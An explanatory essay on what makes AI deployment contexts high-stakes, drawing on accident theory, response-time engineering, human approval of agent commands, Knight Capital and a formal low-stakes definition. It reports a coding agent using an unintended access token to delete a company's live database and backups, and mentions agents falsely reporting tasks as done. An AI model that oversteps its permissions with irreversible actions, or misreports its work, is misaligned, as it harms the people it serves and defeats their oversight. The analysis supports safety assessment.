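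How much it matters that system accidents are "unavoidable" depends on how many systems are running and for how long. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year has only a 0.4% chance of having one in 40 years. Among 1,000 such plants, the chance of at least one accident over the same period is 98%, if their accidents are independent.

Perrow also thought that no way of organising the staff would solve the problem. Tight coupling requires central control, because responses must be fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But only the people close to the equipment can make sense of small, odd failures, so complex interactions require local control. He doubted that an organisation could have both. If a system with both properties could kill hundreds of people in one accident, he wanted society to abandon it, scale it back, or redesign it to be more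 linear and more loosely coupled.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's model case was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled some valves. Without that feedwater, the steam generators carried less heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and expanded. Within about eight seconds, a relief valve had opened to let off pressure and the control rods had dropped into the core, stopping the nuclear reaction, all as designed.

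The core was still giving off heat and needed water. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it. In the control room a light went off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut, but the light only showed whether the valve was getting the signal to open. Emergency pumps had started to supply the steam generators, but two valves on their pipes were closed, possibly since a test two days earlier, and no water got through for eight minutes.

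After two minutes, falling pressure in the reactor triggered another set of pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. A high level there normally meant that the core was covered. The level was rising, and they had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the injection to under 100 gallons a minute.

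About a minute later, the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the core and into the pressurizer, so the gauge now rose as the core lost water. About 100 alarms had gone off by then, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

Someone stopped the leak after 2 hours and 22 minutes by closing a backup valve. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and over half of the core eventually melted. The release of radiation was small. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the 2 million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

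Perrow counted four failures: the fault that stopped the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three had happened before, and he thought the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that fitted no situation in the training manual.

The operators had more than two hours to close one valve. Parts of the plant were tightly coupled, since the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes, but for most of the accident the operators would have had enough time if they had understood the state of the plant. A complex system can therefore take so long to understand that even a long response window runs out.

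### Whether the theory can be tested

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed human, institutional and mechanical failures, and found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial accidents, argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. In his view, better management could have prevented it because the warnings already existed.

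Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* describes an accident in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same kind of relief valve stuck open as later at Three Mile Island, and the operators also cut back the injection of water. The plant was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo circulated within the company for more than a year, and the operators at Three Mile Island never got it.

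Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Power companies were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a workable way of analysing them. The manufacturer's experts also disagreed about whether the advice in the memo was safe. They finally issued new instructions, then partly reversed them after the instructions proved dangerous at another plant.

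Hopkins seems more convincing than Perrow about this accident overall. A very similar incident had occurred 18 months before, so the combination of failures could have been foreseen. But Perrow is more convincing about the people in the control room, who could not have known which of thousands of reports described the accident they were facing.

In 1999 Hopkins made a broader complaint, that Perrow gave no way of measuring complexity or coupling and placed systems on the chart by judgement. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can call a system complex after it has an accident, or say that a system without one hasn't run for long enough. Even Perrow's most concrete forecast is hard to test. In 1981 he expected about 16 more serious nuclear "accidents or near accidents" in the United States within five years, but whether he was right depends on what counts as a near accident.

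Frederick Wolf tried to make the theory testable in a 2001 study of American oil refineries. He scored each refinery's complexity using its processing units and the variables its operators had to control, then compared the score with the refinery's record of accidental releases of hazardous substances. The more complex refineries had more releases, as the theory predicts.

This shows that complexity can be more than a label people attach after an accident, but it is weaker evidence for Perrow's mechanism. A refinery with more units also has more pipes and seals that can leak in ordinary ways, and most releases are not system accidents. Refineries also run continuous processes, so they are all fairly tightly coupled, and comparing them reveals more about complexity than about coupling.

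The theory also covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow reviews the Challenger space shuttle explosion, the Bhopal gas leak in India, the Chernobyl meltdown and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and concludes that none was a system accident. All were avoidable and involved large human mistakes. The Bhopal leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, so severe harm can spread without any baffling interaction. Finding that a system is linear therefore rules out only one way a disaster can happen.

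Some writers on AI have missed this. Bianchi and colleagues say Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, and *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) lists Challenger among the cases the theory explains.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with hardly any accidents, which is odd if accidents in such systems are unavoidable. From the 1980s, a group around Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids to find out how they do it. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) summarises the habits that researchers found in such "high-reliability organisations". These organisations study every near miss, look for several explanations of anything odd, keep a small group aware of the whole operation, practise improvising,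 and let anyone halt the work.

The last habit bears on Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. Everyone on a carrier has absorbed the same rules and the same priority on safety, so the organisation can leave decisions to people on the deck without losing coordination. But a carrier on exercise can also stop launching aircraft when something looks wrong, while the operators of an overheating reactor have no such option. Some of these organisations may be safe partly because they are less tightly coupled than they appear.

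In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, which had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and units protected their own interests instead of learning from mistakes. Sagan also argued that backups can do more harm than good because they add complexity.

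The disagreement depends partly on how one interprets near misses. No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. A high-reliability researcher can take this as proof that the defences worked, while Sagan saw the near misses as signs that luck had played too large a part. The record alone can't show which view is right, because a very good organisation and a lucky one would both have many near misses and no catastrophe.

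Williams and Yampolskiy draw on work by Shrivastava and colleagues that reconciles the theories by looking at how organisations change over time. An organisation may start out reliable, with well-trained people who follow the written procedures. As years pass without an accident, staff drift from those procedures by taking shortcuts that make daily work easier. This does no harm until an emergency or an unusual mission requires everyone to work closely together again. By then they no longer know what to expect of each other, and a normal accident becomes possible. On this view, a context that was safe when an assessor classified it can become dangerous without any change in the technology.

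Dietterich concludes from this research that people should not deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. In his example, face recognition software used by the South Wales Police at 15 public events picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. A police force can tolerate that error rate if staff check each alarm before acting. A lone officer whose body camera runs the same opaque model, with the same error rate, has no chance to check an alarm when facing someone who may be armed.

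### Accidents as failures of control

*High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post, notes that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, studied the same kind of accidents as Perrow and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In her view, safety is a problem of control. Engineers should decide which states a system must never enter, turn these into constraints, and make sure something enforces each one, and an accident means that this enforcement was inadequate.

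An accident can happen even when no component fails. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still high above the ground. The sensors and software worked as specified, but nothing ensured that the engines would keep running until the lander reached the ground.

At Three Mile Island, the obvious constraint was that water must cover the core, but no instrument measured this directly, and training put more emphasis on not overfilling the pressurizer. Perrow himself reports that the manufacturer later made the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, so that the plant relied less on the troublesome valve. This change suggests that engineers can sometimes remove a dangerous interaction once they have seen it. He also reports that one company official was reluctant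 to add a gauge for the core because it would make other problems worse.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of model accuracy), apply Leveson's approach to AI. They argue that in case after case people knew of the hazards and did not act on them, so it is a misconception that disasters result from unforeseeable interactions. They also object to treating a model's good test results as evidence that a deployment is safe, because such tests examine one component, while safety depends on how the model, staff, incentives and surrounding equipment work together. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, also draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's field.

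The claim that people knew beforehand has a weakness that Perrow identified in accident investigations generally. Investigators look for an ignored memo at the plant that had the accident, but nobody looks for similar memos at the plants that didn't. Still, Leveson's approach is more useful than Perrow's for deciding about a deployment. With it, an assessor can name the dangerous states and check what prevents each one. Perrow's chart mainly helps the assessor judge how much to trust the resulting list, which is probably incomplete if the system is complex and tightly coupled.

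### What an AI system adds

Maas argues that AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria, because many models are black boxes and act faster than the older technologies that Perrow studied. Bianchi and colleagues cite GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Both arguments depend on the assumption that opaque systems are interactively complex. An opaque model that sorts apples on a conveyor belt will put some in the wrong crate, but anyone can see where they went. Opacity contributes to a system accident when the model connects other parts of a system, because nobody can predict what it will pass on to them.

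An AI agent often sits between other parts of a system, because people value it for connecting things. A process with 100 stations in a row, each linked only to its neighbours, has 99 links. An agent that can read from and write to every station adds only 100 more, but any two stations (4,950 pairs in all) can now affect each other through it, so the process may no longer be linear.

Replacing several simple programs with one large model can also make errors harder to find. Bianchi and colleagues describe early translation software that worked in separate stages, with checks between them that could catch an error before it reached the next stage. A modern system does everything in a single network without those checks, so people have fewer places to look for errors even though the system nominally has fewer parts.

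An AI agent may mislead its operators as the light at Three Mile Island did, by reporting a job as finished when it has only issued the command. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that tools meant to explain a model's behaviour can also mislead, and that a plausible wrong explanation can be worse than none, just as conflicting gauges added to the confusion in 1979. Operators can fix an AI more easily when it reports only that it has malfunctioned than when it directs them to the wrong fault.

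Maas notes that safeguards such as monitors, automatic cut-offs and tripwires also add parts that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly, and that people take more risks when they trust an automatic safety system. Opacity also makes it harder to recognise near misses, which high-reliability organisations learn from. But Maas leaves open whether later AI systems might make better monitors than current ones, and Dietterich wants AI to watch for anomalies in both the machines and the human team.

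Bianchi and colleagues judged that the AI of their time was complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change as people combined models, and it has. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others through an unsanctioned message board. This kind of unplanned connection is what Perrow meant by a complex interaction. Bianchi and colleagues also stressed how easily anyone can obtain AI models, compared with a reactor or a dam. AI is closer to the thousand plants in the earlier calculation than to the single one, and many of its operators have no safety department.

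Not every AI deployment is prone to system accidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions involved. Williams and Yampolskiy offer a scheme for producing one. For each thing that an AI controls, an assessor grades coupling as low, medium or high, and interactions as linear, moderate or complex, then uses a table to convert the two grades into a risk of a system accident. A robot vacuum cleaner's movements, for example, have medium coupling and moderate interactions, which gives a medium risk.

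The paper acknowledges that the line between linear and complex is "ultimately subjective", since a process that baffles a beginner may look simple to an experienced operator. This is a problem for AI because a major update to a model can turn even experienced operators into beginners. The paper's advice is also hard to follow, because it recommends more centralised control wherever the risk is medium or higher while accepting Perrow's view that centralisation tightens coupling.

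An account of the interactions can reveal problems that grades would not, as an example from a hospital shows. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book by the US agency for healthcare research, singles out hospitals as both complex and tightly coupled, unlike most other healthcare organisations. Suppose a hospital uses one AI agent to order drugs and another to assign nurses. A delivery is late, so the first agent orders a substitute, but in the wrong strength. The substitute takes longer to prepare, and work on the ward falls behind. The second agent responds by moving nurses from checking doses to preparing them, so the late delivery has both caused the error and removed the people who would have caught it.

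Testing each agent separately would not reveal this, because the first has a low error rate and the second did what its makers intended. An assessor could find the problem by tracing what each agent reads and changes, and asking whether one event can both cause an error and weaken the check on it.

Loosening the coupling is one remedy. Bianchi and colleagues suggest requiring a person to confirm an action on a screen before a language model can operate a car's controls. Maas observes that courts which use sentencing software already have such a buffer, because human institutions act on its output slowly enough to spot mistakes. A confirmation screen works less well when people approve requests out of habit, as Maas says operators of automated air defences have done. In the hospital, a fixed rule would be more dependable. It would forbid the second agent from reducing the number of nurses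 who check doses, however far behind the ward is.

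## How much time there is to respond

People who supervise an AI system can prevent harm only if they act before the harm becomes unavoidable. Whether they manage this depends on two lengths of time. The response window runs from the start of a malfunction to the point at which nobody can prevent serious harm any more. The response time is how long people or safeguards need to deal with the malfunction, and it has five parts:

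- Detection: noticing that something is wrong.
- Diagnosis: understanding it well enough to choose a response.
- Decision: choosing the response and getting any approval it needs.
- Action: carrying out the response.
- Effect: waiting for the response to work.

Oversight can prevent the harm only if these parts add up to less than the window:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + effect < response window

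The time a response needs to take effect is easy to forget. A train driver may brake within two seconds of seeing a fallen tree 500 metres ahead, but a train that needs a kilometre to stop will still hit it.

A short window for response is a large part of what Perrow called tight coupling. But a deployment context usually has more than one window. If an AI controller wrongly turns off a hospital's heating in winter, staff may have a few hours before the frailest patients are in danger and a day before the pipes freeze. An assessor therefore has to say which harm the window refers to.

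### How engineers measure the window

In plants that process chemicals or fuel, engineers call the window the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, describes it as the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event, if no safety function acts. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the part that remains once an alarm has sounded:

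time available = (dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

One of Akintoye and Harrow's cases is a gas compressor in a plant that makes para-xylene. The gas normally leaves the compressor at 62°C, the alarm sounds at 80°C, and the equipment's limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 5 degrees a minute, the operators would have eight minutes after the alarm. Real processes don't change at a steady rate, so Akintoye and Harrow also simulated the compressor fault and two others. In all three, the time available was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA recommends as a minimum for safety alarms. They concluded that an alarm and an operator would not be an effective safeguard against these faults.

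The definition measures time from the failure, but the formula measures it from the alarm, so the formula leaves out the time the gas takes to heat from 62°C to 80°C. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee that maintains the international standard says that people often misuse the term "process safety time", so the committee was defining a new term for the longest time the safety equipment may take. A common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time (Dearden, *Specifying SIF Response Time*, 2022).

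Car engineers use the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes this definition from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics. fusabitesize's *FTTI* (2024), a blog post on car safety, gives 500 milliseconds as an example for a car that accelerates by itself. No driver can notice the fault, understand it and brake in half a second, so the car's own electronics have to respond.

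Engineers can record when a fault occurs, but the same paper notes that they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. The standard also requires them to divide the interval into parts, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) finds very little guidance on how to do so. If the interval depends partly on judgement for a car's accelerator, it will depend on judgement even more for an AI agent that can do many different kinds of harm.

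### How much time safety rules give people

Nuclear regulators set a minimum time before a plant's safety may depend on a person. Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, operators should have about 30 minutes to act after a signal that a safety system is needed. Automatic systems should handle anything needed sooner. The guide also quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out on the plant.

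ONR's timeline separates the operator's work from the plant's response. The operator has to finish before the last moment at which a safety system can start and still make the plant safe, because the system also needs time to take effect.

The 30 minutes is a design principle rather than a measurement of how long operators need. ONR chose it because people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed and face many alarms at once. During this period, operators should not be able to switch off a safety system that is responding correctly. A plant built this way would have prevented the operators at Three Mile Island from cutting the water injection a few minutes into the accident.

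ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks, such as a crane driver's response to a fault. The driver is already in control of the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop. Better instruments can also justify less time. *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms*, by the level-gauge maker APG Sensors, gives the default minimum response times under an American standard for fuel tanks as 30 minutes for one category of tank and 15 minutes for a higher category with more reliable gauges.

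Even with enough time to respond, an operator counts as only a modest safeguard. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), treats an ordinary safety alarm with a human response as reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, so plant designers must assume that the alarm and response together fail in at least one of every ten emergencies. Designers can claim a larger reduction only if the alarm meets the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

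### Why a typical response time misleads

Response times vary, so comparing a typical one with the window isn't enough. Suppose a supervisor's response times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick but a few are very slow. If the median is m and the standard deviation of the logarithm is s, then for a window of length w

chance of acting in time = Φ((ln w − ln m) / s)

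where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a median of 20 seconds and s = 0.8, the results are:

| Response window | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 19% |
| 20 seconds | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 69% |
| 60 seconds | 92% |
| 120 seconds | 99% |

The average response time here is 27.5 seconds, but if the supervisor had exactly that long, they would be too late in about a third of cases. To act in time in 99.9% of cases, they would need almost four minutes, or 12 times the median response time.

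These figures apply only if the assessor knows the window. If the window also varies from case to case, with a median of 60 seconds and the same spread, the chance of acting in time falls from 92% to 83%. Because some malfunctions are much faster than others, a safeguard that looks adequate for the typical one can fail often.

### Drivers who take over from an automated car

Some of the best measurements of people supervising automation come from research on partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take control after a warning or a critical event. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. These had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A lognormal curve fitted them better than a normal one, but this only indirectly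 supports the shape in the example, because the data are group averages rather than individual drivers' times.

Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. A warning saved 0.58 seconds, although *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger benefit of 64.7%.

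Drivers also took longer when they had more time. In one experiment, participants with a 60-second countdown took control after 19.8 seconds on average. In another, they braked within 0.87 seconds when a red stop sign appeared. The lognormal example does not include this effect because it uses the same response times for every window. An assessor who timed people in a relaxed drill would probably underestimate how fast they can move in an emergency.

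Fast reactions can still be poor ones. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) review 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and report that drivers with very little time tend to overreact. The researchers count a takeover as complete at the driver's first conscious input, usually when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. A driver can do either without having understood the traffic. Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote the 2019 study, add in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individuals can take much longer than the averages suggest, and that the collisions are among the outliers.

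Almost all the studies in the 2019 analysis used simulators, and only five used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure may not apply to someone who has been watching a film.

More time to respond helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues find that drivers take over from an automated car more successfully when they have somewhat more time than they need, but less successfully when the warning comes far too early. Drivers may take such an early warning for a false alarm and decide not to respond.

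### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Someone reviewing an AI agent often can't see what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A harmless command can also be the last step in a forbidden series, so the reviewer may need to know what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a screen that shows reviewers the combined consequences of the agent's steps.

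Reviewers hurry even though the agent will wait as long as they want for an answer. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent do everything without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

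According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a test with dangerous commands, in which Anthropic's human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the software vendor Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

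By HSE's measure for plant alarms, the testers reduced the risk by a factor of less than 1.2 and the classifier reduced it by a factor of about 9. The comparison is rough, because a safety alarm goes off rarely while a coding agent may ask for permission every minute. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour automatic review, since it reports that customers who use automatic review get more work done. But 13.6% is so low that the human reviewers would be a weak safeguard even in a much more favourable test.

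If a team of agents proposes 600 commands an hour, a single reviewer has six seconds for each. With the response times from the lognormal example, six seconds would be enough for about 7% of the commands. A reviewer who keeps up with the agents therefore approves most commands without enough time to assess them, and the organisation still records those commands as approved by a human.

Approvers with time to judge requests need fewer and better ones. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, which suggests that they read a request when it covers a whole task. Automation can also filter requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a set of 18 actions in an experiment. A model allowed eight of them and passed the other ten to a person, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. *Let the Agent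 Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user could undo the action, so that people can focus on the ones they can't undo.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of US share trading in 2012. In late July, it began installing new code on the eight servers of its order router. The router was ordinary automated software, not AI, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the company, describes what followed.

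A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. The setting meant to activate the new code activated Power Peg instead. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg no longer stopped when it had filled an order.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began e-mailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled", and they sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. The company had almost an hour and a half to fix the server before it could do any damage, but nobody acted in that time. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

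When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. At the episode's average rate, Knight would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and the volume of trades made it lag.

Knight's technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because those servers began running Power Peg as well.

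Knight stopped the orders at roughly 10:15, after about 45 minutes. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the company lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC said such speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight's slow response also contributed to the loss. Staff noticed the problem around the opening of the market but spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing it, although they could have disconnected the router without a diagnosis. The SEC criticised Knight for not telling its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. An automatic cut-off would have been faster still, and Knight already had one for some of another trading group's strategies.

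### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms, had far less time to respond. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, that contained the live database. PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that one command had deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

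gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a blog post, describes why nothing stopped the command. The agent had found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. Crane's team didn't know that the same token could delete live data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too. The most recent backup that PocketOS could still use was three months old.

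Crane publicly appealed to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but more than 60 times as long as the nine-second deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, which also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account and may be unreliable.

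Watching the agent more closely would hardly have helped. A supervisor with the response times from the lognormal example would have acted within nine seconds in only 16% of cases, and acting would have helped only if the command could still be cancelled after it started. A token with fewer permissions, a confirmation step before the deletion, or backups stored elsewhere could have worked. Because the data turned out to be recoverable, there were much more than nine seconds to prevent its permanent loss, but not to prevent the outage.

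### Fast systems and short windows

The time available to respond depends on how soon a system's output does something that people can't undo, not on how quickly the system produces that output. A bank's software can prepare 10,000 payments in a minute, but if the bank holds them until the next morning, staff have hours to cancel them. A driverless shuttle can leave almost no time even at walking pace, about 1.4 metres a second, because it reaches a pedestrian one metre away in 0.7 seconds.

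A long window doesn't guarantee a successful response, as Three Mile Island showed. In one of Stix and colleagues' scenarios, an email assistant that induces anxiety could do harm for years before anyone connected the anxiety with the software and intervened. Assessors who look only for fast failures would miss malfunctions like this, which take the longest to detect.

### Whether short windows favour automation

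One objection to the idea that short windows raise the stakes is that people often automate a task because they are too slow to do it themselves. A driver can't react within half a second to stop a car's electronics from causing sudden acceleration, and ONR prefers automatic systems for fast faults because it considers them more reliable than operators. On this view, a short window is a reason to use automation, and treating it as a danger sign could keep people in jobs they do badly.

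The objection is right about hazards that exist with or without automation, such as an overheating reactor. But the automation can also malfunction, and people may have just as little time to correct its mistakes. Suppose a site has 100 emergencies a year, and each must be stopped within 10 seconds to prevent harm. With the response times from the lognormal example, people would stop 19 and the other 81 would do harm. An automatic system would stop 99, but it would also act wrongly ten times a year, and people would catch 19% of these errors in time. About eight wrong actions would then do harm, so there would be about nine harmful events a year instead of 81.

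Automation is clearly better in this case, even though people can rarely correct it. The advantage disappears if each wrong action does ten times as much harm as a missed emergency, because the total harm then equals that of 82 missed emergencies. Whether to automate therefore depends on how severe the automation's mistakes are, as well as on how fast people can respond. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to weigh the benefits and risks of reducing human oversight before they widen an AI system's permissions.

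A short window can therefore be a good reason to automate and still make the context high-stakes, because the deployer can't count on a person to correct the system and needs stronger safeguards elsewhere. When PocketOS gave a coding agent access to its systems, no emergency required a deletion within nine seconds. The agent's speed only saved some working time, and making it wait for confirmation would have lost very little of that.

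The nuclear example also supports automation that is narrower than a general AI agent. A reactor's safety system can do only a few things, such as shut down the reactor or start the cooling, and engineers can test it against a list of faults. If it acts unnecessarily, the plant usually loses some electricity production. An AI agent with broad permissions can act wrongly in many more ways, some of them irreversible.

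The same reasoning favours fast automatic safeguards on the AI itself, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous commands or a limit that disconnects a trading system. These work best where stopping is safe, which it is not for an aircraft in flight. In missile defence, a system that does nothing can be as deadly as one that fires by mistake. A deployer who can't rely on stopping the system has to limit in advance what it can do.

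## How the three criteria combine, tested on hard cases

Severe consequences, high complexity and a short response window often occur together, as at a nuclear plant, but a classification also has to handle contexts with only one or two of them. If all three are required, those contexts are not high-stakes. If the criteria can offset one another, a context with severe enough consequences can be high-stakes even when there is plenty of time to respond.

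The definition by Stix and colleagues requires both severe impact and escalation, but either complexity or limited time might be enough to meet the escalation condition. The definition doesn't settle whether a context with extreme severity needs less of these features than one with moderate severity.

### A formal definition of low stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more exact account in 2021, though for a different purpose. He wanted to study how to find a good training objective without also having to prevent sudden disasters, so he defined a situation in which any small group of decisions has little effect. In that situation, developers can let an AI system make mistakes, collect data on them, and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens.

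The definition considers a system that makes T decisions in a row, and it uses two quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any single decision can change the value of the outcome, assuming that all later decisions are good ones.
- k is the delay before correction, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.

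The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before its developers correct it. Stakes are low when ρk is small relative to the total value at risk. The formal goal is for the system to do nearly as well as a perfectly aligned one, with a total shortfall of at most

constant × ρ × k × √T

Because of the square root, the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions. Suppose ρ is $1, k is 10 and the constant is 1. The shortfall is then at most $1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 10 cents per decision, and at most $10,000 over a million decisions, or one cent per decision. If ρ were $1 billion, the formula would allow a shortfall of $1 trillion over the first 10,000 decisions, so the guarantee would be worthless.

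Christiano offered this as an easier problem to solve first, not as a description of the real world. It requires, for example, that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. But like the definition of a high-stakes context, it describes the situation rather than the software. Both ρ and k depend on what the decisions control and how soon people can correct them.

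### Counting the decisions before a halt

Retraining a model can take days or weeks, and an operator who notices a malfunction would normally halt the system first. For judging a deployment, k can therefore stand for the number of decisions the system makes before people can halt it:

k = decisions per second × response time in seconds

The response time includes detection and diagnosis as well as the halt itself. Three invented systems show how the product behaves:

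| System | Decisions before the halt (k) | Most that one decision can lose (ρ) | Most it can lose in total (ρk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent that places 2 orders a second and takes 35 seconds to halt | 70 | $1,000 | $70,000 |
| Advertising program that makes 1,000 bids a second and takes a minute to halt | 60,000 | $1 | $60,000 |
| Controller that can destroy a gas terminal with one command | 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion |

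The advertising program makes over 800 times as many decisions as the purchasing agent before anyone halts it, but its maximum loss is smaller. Halting either one twice as fast would halve its maximum loss. A faster halt would not help at the gas terminal, because the first command does all the damage. The terminal's operator has to require approval before the command takes effect or prevent the system from issuing it.

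Knight Capital and PocketOS had these two problems. Knight lost about $460 million on 4 million trades, or only about $115 each, so the damage came from the number of trades. At the same average rate of loss, a halt after 35 seconds would have limited the total to about $6 million. PocketOS lost access to its database through a single command.

Christiano's version of k assumes that retraining repairs the system, so the slow growth in his formula depends on the system learning from its errors. An operator who only halts and restarts the system can't count on slow growth, because halting doesn't repair it. If the operator restarts the purchasing agent with the same fault, it can lose another $70,000. One such episode a week would cost up to $3.64 million a year.

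Severity and time are multiplied, so a large ρ can make up for a small k. But if either factor is close to zero, the other has to be enormous to compensate.

### Where the product goes wrong

The formula has no separate term for complexity, but complexity makes ρ hard to know. The PocketOS team could reasonably have assumed that an agent in a staging environment would damage test data at worst. But the agent found an access token that put the live database at risk, which raised the true ρ to the value of that database. Nobody on the team knew the token could do this. When parts of a system interact in unexpected ways, the largest possible loss may depend on a connection that no one has recorded.

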